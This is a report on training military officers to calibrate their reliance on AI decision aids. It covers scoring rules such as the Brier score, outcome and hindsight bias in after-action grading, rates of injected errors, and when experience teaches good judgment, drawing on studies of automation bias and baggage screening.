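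If a unit knows that its thresholds always lie between 5 and 30 percent, its trainer could score only that range, as *Weighted Brier Score* suggests for medical decisions with known stakes. Officers would then have no reason to distinguish a 60 percent chance of error from a 90 percent one, since they should override in both cases. For general training, the ordinary Brier score is safer, because the same officer may later use the aid for decisions with very different stakes.

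### Which score to use in training

| Score | What it rewards | How a trainee could game it | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | Right final answers | Accept everything from a mostly accurate aid | Very easy |
| Override rates for right and wrong advice | A wide gap between the two | Difficult if the trainer looks at both | Easy |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice | Enter false first answers | Fairly easy |
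| Sensitivity (*d*′) | Telling right advice from wrong | Difficult, but it takes many decisions to measure | Hard |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | Coming close to the best possible choices | Accept everything to avoid discrimination loss | Hard |
| Total cost of errors | Good choices at the stated costs | Always accept or always override when one cost dominates | Easy if shown as points |
| Brier score for the chance that the aid is wrong | Honest and informative probabilities | State the aid's average error rate every time | Fairly easy if shown as points |

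The Brier score is the best basis for training because it alone among these measures gives an officer a reason to report exactly how doubtful she is. It still needs support from another measure. With the aid that is weak in fog, an officer who always reports a 20 percent chance of error will be perfectly calibrated and score 0.16. An officer who reports 10 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in fog will score 0.12. The difference looks small, but only the second officer knows when to override. The trainer should therefore report calibration and discrimination separately, and show each officer how often she overrode right advice and how often she overrode wrong advice.

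Most trainees will find penalty points easier to follow than decimals. Multiplying the squared error by 100 gives round numbers.

| Stated chance that the aid is wrong | Points lost if it was right | Points lost if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 81 |
| 30% | 9 | 49 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 |

Trainees may learn little from points alone, since Martin and Mandel found no benefit from feedback based on a similar rule. An instructor would still have to explain what an officer's record shows and what she should change. Prizes for the highest scorer would also undermine the scoring system, because a trainee who is behind could gain by making extreme guesses and hoping to get lucky.

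All of these scores require a clear definition of a wrong output, which is hard to give for a summary. The trainer could ask the officer a narrower question, such as how likely it is that the summary omits an enemy unit mentioned in the source documents. The trainer can then score the answer like any other forecast, if someone has checked the documents before the exercise begins.

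## What goes wrong when reliance decisions are graded by their results?

Even a sound decision to accept an aid's advice sometimes has a bad result. Scores allow for this when they cover many decisions. But instructors also comment on single decisions, usually after they know the result. People who judge a decision when they already know its result tend to make two separate errors.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

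Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. An instructor with this bias may agree that the advice had a 90 percent chance of being right and still fault the officer for accepting it. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning a result, how likely it was beforehand. An instructor with this bias thinks the officer should have seen the error coming.

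Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated the first error by stating the odds. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life but kills 8 percent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said they should not, but those seven showed the bias too.

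Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the bypass story. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

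People also judge a decision by how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a man who took a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. They rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An officer who overrides an aid could be judged the same way, because an exercise usually reveals what would have happened if she had accepted the aid's advice.

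The classic evidence for hindsight bias comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Israeli students read short accounts of real events, such as Britain's war of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some accounts gave no outcome, while others presented one of the four as if it had happened. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

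Later attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' 2025 preprint *Hindsight Bias*, found at most a very small effect among 431 Brazilians. Outcome bias is therefore better established than hindsight bias, at least in judgments of short written cases.

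### One unlucky trainee in ten

Suppose ten trainees each receive a yes-or-no identification that has a 90 percent chance of being right, given everything they could have checked. Both kinds of error are equally bad, so all ten should accept, and they do. On average, one of the ten identifications will be wrong. If exactly one is wrong, an instructor who grades by results will pass nine trainees and fail the tenth for making the same decision.

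Foster may conclude that she should trust the aid less. If she starts overriding a fifth of such advice at random, she will get 74 out of 100 answers right instead of 90. The other nine may also learn something false, for example that the aid needs no checking.

A bad result can put people off an adviser. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska had 212 people imagine losing money after consulting an AI or a human expert about airline tickets, a jacket or shares. Those who had followed wrong advice were much less willing to use the adviser again than those who had rejected right advice. Some of this difference was reasonable, since only the first group's adviser had been wrong. But if Foster already knows from a long record that the aid is right 90 percent of the time, she learns almost nothing from one more error. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards, where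 a player learns about the deck from a draw only if its composition is unknown.

Luck still affects the score for a single decision when people give probabilities. If Foster said there was a 10 percent chance that the aid was wrong, and it was wrong, she gets 81 penalty points on the scale described earlier, while a trainee who said 50 percent gets only 25. But over ten decisions where the chance of error really is 10 percent, Foster would have the worse total only about once in 80 times. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck on the percentage of right answers. For someone who always accepts advice with a 10 percent chance of error, luck typically shifts that percentage by 30 percentage points on one decision, 6 over 25 decisions and 3 over 100. The shifts are larger if the aid's errors come in clusters, for instance because one faulty sensor affects a whole morning's cases.

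However, averaging over more decisions does not remove an instructor's hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. If the same happened here, an instructor reviewing advice that had a 10 percent chance of error would put that chance at about 18 percent after seeing the advice fail and about 5 percent after seeing it succeed. Suppose the stakes were such that officers should override advice when its chance of error is above 15 percent. The instructor would then wrongly fault officers for accepting the advice every time it failed, and a longer exercise would only produce more of these criticisms.

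### Blame in after-action reviews

In an after-action review, a unit compares what it planned with what happened, works out why, and decides what to change. This invites both biases because the review starts from a result and looks for causes. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes safety researchers who warn that reviewers who know the outcome tend to miss the uncertainties and competing demands people faced at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss is narrow and uninformative. Instructors who have planted errors in an aid's advice knew the answers from the start, so they never had to judge the cases without them, as the officers did.

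Reviewers may also judge an officer who overrode good advice differently from one who accepted bad advice. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a physician's choice of chemotherapy dose. The physician had either followed or rejected an AI's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

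| Who judged | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI overridden | Nonstandard dose, AI followed | Nonstandard dose, AI overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

When the dose and the harm were the same, every group rated the physician higher for following the AI than for overriding it, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. Physicians who overrode the AI to depart from standard care received the lowest ratings. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, physicians received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice, presumably because those who rejected it could give standard care instead.

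Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged the radiologists less harshly when told the AI's error rates. An instructor could also give the aid's error rates at the start of a review, so that everyone knows how often it raises false alarms.

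Accepting an aid's advice only partly protects a person from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people who had delegated a task that went badly were judged less harshly if a machine had failed than if a person had. But Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers blame people more for an AI's mistake if those people could have taken control. An officer who can override an aid is always in that position. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether someone had broken a norm, not on whether the culprit was human or machine. If the same is true in the military, a unit's own rules about checking an aid's output will largely determine whom its reviewers blame.

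Officers could therefore learn opposite lessons from bad results. Foster's failure might make her wary of the aid, while a colleague who sees reviewers criticize overrides might start accepting all of the aid's output to protect himself. Either change would only shift the officer's bias for or against the aid.

### Four remedies

Writing down probabilities and reasons before the result is known takes little effort and protects against faulty memory. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. A written record would have corrected their memories. It would also show whether an officer accepted advice after checking it or out of habit.

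But a record may not change how predictable a result feels. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin describes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans before seeing their data found their results no more or less expected than the others did. The scientists chose whether to register, so this is weak evidence about cause and effect. Still, an instructor should read the officer's record aloud during the review, because simply having a record may not reduce hindsight bias.

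Another remedy is to tell graders to consider only what the officer could have known at the time. Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 without the instruction. When students guessed what others who did not know the outcome had thought, the effect was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant. Graders probably need more than an instruction, such as a copy of the screen and messages the officer had in front of her. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before people judged them reduced outcome bias.

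Instructors can also score a decision by its expected value. If Foster's advice had a 90 percent chance of being right, accepting it earns 90 points and overriding it earns 10, whatever happens. All ten trainees then get the same mark. This removes luck from the score, but somebody has to know the probability. Exercise designers know it when they set an aid's error rate for each type of case, but nobody knows the chance that a newly written summary has left out something vital. If instructors estimate that chance after the summary has failed, hindsight can again bias the score.

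The probability also has to reflect every clue the officer could see. Suppose the aid is right 90 percent of the time overall, but one photograph shows a tow bar that marks the supposed tank as an inflatable decoy. An officer who notices the tow bar and overrides the aid has made an excellent decision, but a score based on the 90 percent average would give her only 10 points.

The surest way to prevent both biases is to keep the grader from learning the result. One instructor can run the exercise while another, who doesn't know which outputs are wrong, grades the officers' records. The first instructor can share the results after grading, because the officers still need them to learn how often the aid fails. This takes more staff, and an experienced grader may still guess which outputs are wrong, particularly if the exercise reuses old cases.

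Fairer grades may not change how people use an aid, though. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant delegated a risky investment to another, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The delegator then rewarded or penalized the investor. Delegators who knew the result let it influence them, whether the investor or the algorithm had made the choice. But investors relied on the algorithm to the same extent whether delegators set rewards before or after learning the result.

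### Answering for results or for reasoning

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, as when graders judge officers' written reasons without knowing the results. Outcome accountability means answering for how the decision turned out. In the largest test, Welton Chang and other members of the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. They reported in 2017 that forecasters who answered only for results became more accurate than those who answered only for reasoning, although psychologists have often warned that outcome accountability harms judgment. The gap grew over time, but those who answered only for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only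 for reasoning, and shared more useful knowledge than those who answered only for results.

These forecasters made many forecasts, so their good and bad luck could even out. The result supports grading by outcomes over a long series of reliance decisions, but not failing Foster on the outcome of a single decision.

Results can also reveal what a grader cannot see. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are fair evidence of a decision's quality when the decision-maker knew things the judge did not, especially when she has reason to mislead the judge about them. An officer may have noticed something odd about an image that she can't put into words, and a grader who relies on her written justification would give her no credit for it. Other officers will learn which justifications earn marks. They can tick a box saying they checked a summary against its sources without opening the sources.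 Counting the wrong summaries they accepted would expose this.

The case for grading the process instead of the result is strongest when results are few or ambiguous. In *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) observes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. When a staff produces two plans in a week-long exercise, its instructors have far too few results to average, so they have to judge its reasoning.

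An exercise can therefore score results over dozens of identifications with known answers, and grade the reasoning behind each plan before anyone knows how the plan turned out. Instructors can also check their own grading by marking the reasoning behind some of the identifications. If the officers with the best marks are no better than the others at telling right outputs from wrong ones, the instructors are probably rewarding the wrong habits.

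## How often should the AI aid be wrong in training?

Scoring dozens of an officer's identifications can measure how well she catches the aid's errors only if the aid gets enough of them wrong. Suppose she catches half of the aid's wrong outputs in the long run. Over *n* wrong outputs, chance typically shifts her measured rate by √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*), the standard error. With 25 wrong outputs, that is 10 percentage points. If the aid errs 5 percent of the time, she needs about 500 decisions to see 25 wrong outputs, which takes more than eight hours at one decision a minute.

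| Aid's error rate | Decisions for 25 wrong outputs (standard error of 10 points) | Decisions for 100 wrong outputs (standard error of 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 83 | 333 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 |

Even with 25 wrong outputs, an officer who scores 50 percent could plausibly have a true rate from 30 to 70 percent.

Airports face the same problem, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated the reliability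 of the screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. It usually took about 100 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication of performance. For scores that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 projections. The software targeted 2.9 percent of bags, so a screener had to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 projections.

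As screeners improved, it took more projected threats to tell them apart. Once they found about nine in ten of the threats, they differed too little for the scores to separate them. A trainer who plants only obvious errors in an AI aid's advice would have the same difficulty, because most trainees would catch nearly all of them.

### How injected errors change the odds

Deliberately placing wrong outputs among the aid's advice, called error injection, makes training much shorter, but it also changes how much an officer should worry when she notices something odd.

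Suppose the aid labels vehicles in photographs, and a blurred outline appears in 60 percent of the cases it gets wrong and 15 percent of those it gets right. This warning sign is four times as common in wrong cases as in right ones, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of an error by four. If 30 percent of the aid's outputs are wrong, the odds rise from 30:70 to 120:70, a 63 percent chance of error. If only 5 percent are wrong, the odds rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a 17 percent chance.

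| In 1,000 outputs | Training, 30% wrong | Field, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with a blur | 180 | 30 |
| Right outputs with a blur | 105 | 143 |
| Chance of error if there is a blur | 63% | 17% |
| Chance of error if there is no blur | 17% | 2% |
| Right answers if the officer accepts everything | 700 | 950 |
| Right answers if she overrides every output with a blur | 775 | 838 |

The last two rows are for questions with two possible answers. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the officer should override the aid on blurred cases in training and accept its answers on them in the field. If she kept overriding it in the field, she would get about 112 fewer answers right in every 1,000. Overriding helps only where the aid is wrong more than 20 percent of the time.

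Weighing the errors differently changes which cases are affected, but the problem remains. In the earlier example, the officer should override a "military" label when its chance of being false is above 10 percent. She should therefore override the blurred cases in both training and the field. But she should override the unblurred cases only in training, where their chance of error is 17 percent. In the field it is below 10 percent, so she should accept them.

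The officer can still use what she learned about the blur, since it remains four times as likely on wrong outputs as on correct ones. She needs to adjust only for the lower error rate. The drop from 30 percent to 5 percent divides the odds of error by about eight, whatever warning sign she sees.

### Do people adjust when the rate changes?

This would matter less if officers adjusted quickly when they returned to normal work. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do with AI errors, but psychologists have studied a similar problem, called the low-prevalence effect, in people who search images for cancers, weapons or letters. As these targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50 percent to 1 percent.

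*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

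Telling people after each case whether they had been right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback repeatedly confirms that targets are rare. Officers will therefore probably learn the exercise's error rate from scored practice, whether or not the trainer intends this.

What people learn from feedback in one session can also carry over into the next. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 photographs, of which either 50 or 20 percent showed melanoma. When a block included feedback, people were more willing to report melanoma in the next block if the rate had been 50 percent, and less willing if it had been 20 percent. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next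 block.

The shifts were small to moderate, but they did not shrink between the first and second halves of the next block. The delay between the first two blocks, which could be several days, made no significant difference. Sensitivity hardly changed. If officers react the same way to AI errors, an afternoon with an aid that is often wrong would leave them too ready to override a better one, and 80 decisions at the realistic rate might not correct this. But Wolfe did not tell participants the rates, so officers who know them might adjust faster.

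### Operators who had seen the aid fail

Getting people to check an aid at all may take far fewer errors than measuring their skill. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

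In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had seen misses in training, 18 percent failed to catch that fault in time, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard the warning. By the time the aid missed another fault, both groups had seen it fail, and the figures were 18 and 22 percent.

The students' training did not carry over to another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students accepted it, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each of an aid's functions. An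 officer who has caught false "tank" labels may still not look for tanks the aid failed to mark.

A single failure can have a lasting effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar task that ended with a wrong diagnosis. Among students who had not seen the aid fail before, 20 percent accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 percent of those who had also seen one at the start. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came just before the final one made no significant difference. One failure followed by 20 successes is an error rate of just under 5 percent, so even a realistic error rate can be enough to make people check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that an aid's failures affect its users more strongly than its successes.

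But checking the aid's diagnosis doesn't always prevent errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, four of them apparently without taking it in. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is too pessimistic if it means training has no effect, but some people in both experiments still made errors after seeing the aid fail.

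These experiments can't establish how often an aid should fail in training. They measured how well people checked the aid and how often they missed its errors, but not how often they rejected correct diagnoses. The students could also find the right answer by looking up tank levels and flow rates, so suspicion did little more than slow them down. An officer who has only a blurred outline can't check the aid's advice that way, and her suspicion may lead her to reject good advice.

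Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports varying the aid's error rate in training, but it doesn't prove that people using a very accurate aid would do better by overriding it more often.

### Making the errors realistic

If planted errors differ from the aid's natural ones, officers may learn to spot only the planted ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this risk by having people search for a T among tilted Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. In one block, about half of the participants also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, and participants saw where it was after answering. The extra displays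 increased the share of Ts they found in the ordinary ones.

In the next experiment, people searched for both T and O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. When one letter appeared in only a fifth of the extra displays, people still improved at finding it, though less. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but did not search more items overall. A trainer who plants mostly decoys labeled as tanks might therefore teach officers to examine tank labels and neglect other labels.

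The extra displays did not noticeably increase false alarms, but false alarms were so rare that a small rise would have been hard to detect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms.

Planted errors can also look artificial. In threat image projection, a bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners with 600 such images. About one in six images had a badly aligned threat, which made the threat easier to find. They estimate that removing these flaws would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.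 The choice of bags distorted results more. When they left out threats projected into uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

Screeners' scores on projected threats predict how well they find real objects. Buser and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79 percent of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. An officer's score on planted errors could likewise overstate her ability to catch real errors.

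The airport's scores also counted only the threats screeners found, not the harmless bags they suspected. A trainer who copied this scoring would reward officers for overriding the aid every time.

The best source of wrong outputs is probably the aid itself. The trainer can save errors the aid has made on real or exercise material and replay them among its correct outputs. An error the trainer invents may differ in style, or appear in a case the aid would never get wrong. Before the exercise, the trainer could ask a few colleagues to pick out the planted errors without seeing the source material. If they can, officers will be able to as well.

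The mix of errors matters as well as their number. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people used two AI aids to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers chose cases so that each aid was right half the time, but one aid was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice only 12 percent of the time with this aid, compared with 55 percent with the balanced one. They still picked up the unbalanced aid's bias, becoming more likely to diagnose dengue before seeing its advice as they worked with it.

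The researchers had told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, so rejecting a dengue diagnosis was often reasonable. But dengue was common among the study's cases. A trainer who describes one set of conditions but uses another could cause the same confusion.

A trainer can also raise the error rate without injecting errors, by changing the mix of cases. If half the cases are foggy instead of a fifth, the aid that is weak in fog will be wrong 35 percent of the time instead of 20, and an officer will see 25 wrong outputs in about 71 decisions instead of 125. If she learns the error rate for each kind of weather, she can use those rates unchanged in the field. This works only if she can tell which kind of case she has and the aid's weaknesses are already known.

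### Choosing a training schedule

The table compares four schedules for an aid that errs 5 percent of the time in the field.

| Schedule | Decisions for 25 wrong outputs | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong throughout | 500 | Officers learn how often to override in the field | They see few errors of each kind |
| 30% wrong, and officers know it | 83 | They get plenty of practice with warning signs | They override too much afterwards |
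| Equal blocks with 10% and 30% wrong | 125 | They practice adjusting to a new rate | They confuse the rates if nobody announces them |
| 30% wrong, then 100 decisions with 5% wrong | 167 | They learn the signs and then the field rate | The last block may be too short to change their habits |

None of the experiments described here compared these schedules. The last one is the most promising for a short course because each part can measure something different. The first 67 decisions include about 20 wrong outputs and show roughly how many the officer catches. The final 100 include only about five wrong outputs, so they mainly show how often she overrides good advice. If she still overrides every blurred case, she will reject about 14 of the 95 right outputs. If she has adjusted, and the two errors are equally bad, she should reject hardly any because of a blur.

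A longer course could also vary the aid's error rate between blocks to prepare officers for updates to the aid and unfamiliar conditions. The trainer should announce the rate before each block and ask officers to estimate the chance that each output is wrong. In the example, an officer who understands the change will lower her estimate for a blurred case from about 63 percent to 17 percent. If she keeps saying 60 percent, the trainer can show her the calculation before the habit causes mistakes on real cases.

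Telling officers the rate may not be enough, though. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* discusses studies in which people relied more on how often targets had appeared than on what they had been told. But *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites searches in which telling people that targets would be rare produced the low-prevalence effect, even after long exposure to the displays. Officers therefore probably need both to be told the rate and to practise at it.

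Airports keep inserting false threats during normal work, which keeps screeners in practice and supplies new scores. Doing the same with a targeting aid in live operations would be dangerous, since an officer might act on a planted error before anyone could withdraw it, so regular exercises are safer. For live work, a second person's check may be a better use of time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

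Feedback on planted errors can also create a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that when the software reports that it has not inserted a threat, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Instructors should therefore tell officers whether each output was right, not just whether it contained a planted error.

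## When does experience teach good judgment, and do military exercises qualify?

Officers will spend far more hours with AI aids at work than in any exercise, so it would be cheaper to let them learn from ordinary use. But people at work often don't find out whether an aid was right, and Jones and colleagues suspect this is true of much everyday AI use. Psychologists have studied when experience improves judgment and when it only makes people more confident.

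### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when people get plentiful, accurate feedback that links their judgments to the results. In a wicked environment, the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He felt patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease, so more experience could only have made him more confident.

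An officer could make the same mistake. If an aid labels a car as hostile and she accepts the label, a patrol may approach with weapons raised. If this frightens the driver into speeding away, everyone will conclude that the aid was right.

Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if the setting where people learn matches the setting where they use what they have learned, apart from random error. In their example, a personnel manager hires people with high test scores. He never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and the people he hires may do well because they get excellent mentors. The applicant pool may also change without his noticing, for instance if the local university lowers its admission standards. A larger sample reduces random error but may not help with mismatches like these.

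### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one option and found it was enough. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

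They agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening or will happen next, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

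Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. They could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague then confirmed the findings at another hospital and created a program to teach new nurses the early signs of infection. In the same way, an instructor could question officers who are good at catching an aid's errors and teach their cues to the rest.

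The two accounts suggest five conditions to check before relying on experience to teach good judgment. The table applies them to two kinds of forecasting and two kinds of military exercise.

| | Weather forecasting | Geopolitical forecasting | Target-identification drill | Staff planning exercise with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Yes, often within a day | Seldom, it can take months or years | Yes, within seconds | Partly, after several days |
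| Complete feedback | Yes, whatever the forecast was | Partly, since many outcomes are unclear | Yes, if instructors also give the answer after overrides | No, the staff rarely sees how a rejected plan would have done |
| Stable cues | Yes for rain and temperature, less so for hail | Weak, especially for the distant future | Yes, until the aid, the sensors or the enemy's methods change | Uncertain, and a new version of the model may change them |
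| Enough repetitions | Yes | Few on any one subject | Yes, hundreds in a few days | No, a few plans in a week |
| Practice cases that resemble later use | Yes, the work is the same | Yes, if analysts forecast their own subjects | Only if the images and working conditions are realistic | Doubtful, because each operation is different |

The ratings for geopolitical forecasting are open to dispute. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasts as nearly impossible, because experts in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But the Canadian analysts' excellent record shows that some political questions offer usable cues. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarize, placed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly.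 This fits the table's contrast between identifying targets and forecasting politics, though the Canadian record suggests that a whole profession is too broad a category to judge this way.

### What officers don't learn when they override

Feedback is selective when people's choices affect whether they learn the results. If an officer accepts a "military" label and her unit attacks the vehicle, someone will probably inspect the wreck, but if she overrides the label, the vehicle drives away and she may never find out what it was. With a "civilian" label, she is more likely to find out if she overrides it, because accepting it means leaving the vehicle alone.

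The next table follows an officer through 200 "military" labels.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Does she learn the result in operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 130 | 20 | Yes |
| Overridden | 30 | 20 | No |
| Total | 160 | 40 | |

The aid was right 80 percent of the time. If she counts only the results she saw, she will think it was right in 130 cases out of 150, or 87 percent. If she assumes that all her overrides were correct, she will think it was right in 130 out of 200, or 65 percent, and that she caught 50 errors when she caught only 20. The same experience can make her trust the aid too much or too little, depending on how she treats the missing results.

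Research on hiring suggests that the second mistake is common. According to *Why don't they learn?*, managers often get no feedback on the candidates they reject and probably assume the rejections were right. They then see many of their decisions as correct, which strengthens their faith in their intuition. *Living and Learning*, which reports two experiments with a recruitment task, suggests that people cannot adjust for gaps in their experience even when their own choices created the gaps.

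*Constructivist Coding* gives a more hopeful result. People who learned from selective feedback performed no worse afterwards, and they reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. Filling in unseen outcomes this way should do little harm when most rejected cases really were bad. But the officer in the table was wrong in 30 of her 50 overrides, so she would be badly misled if she assumed her overrides were successes.

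Selective feedback can also make a bad first impression permanent. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever turned out badly and so never discover that it usually turns out well. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of making at least one error in its first three outputs. An officer who stops using it after such an error will get no further evidence about it, while a colleague who starts out trusting it too much will keep seeing results. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) likewise treats reliance as a sequence of linked decisions, in which an operator's preference for automatic or manual control changes over time.

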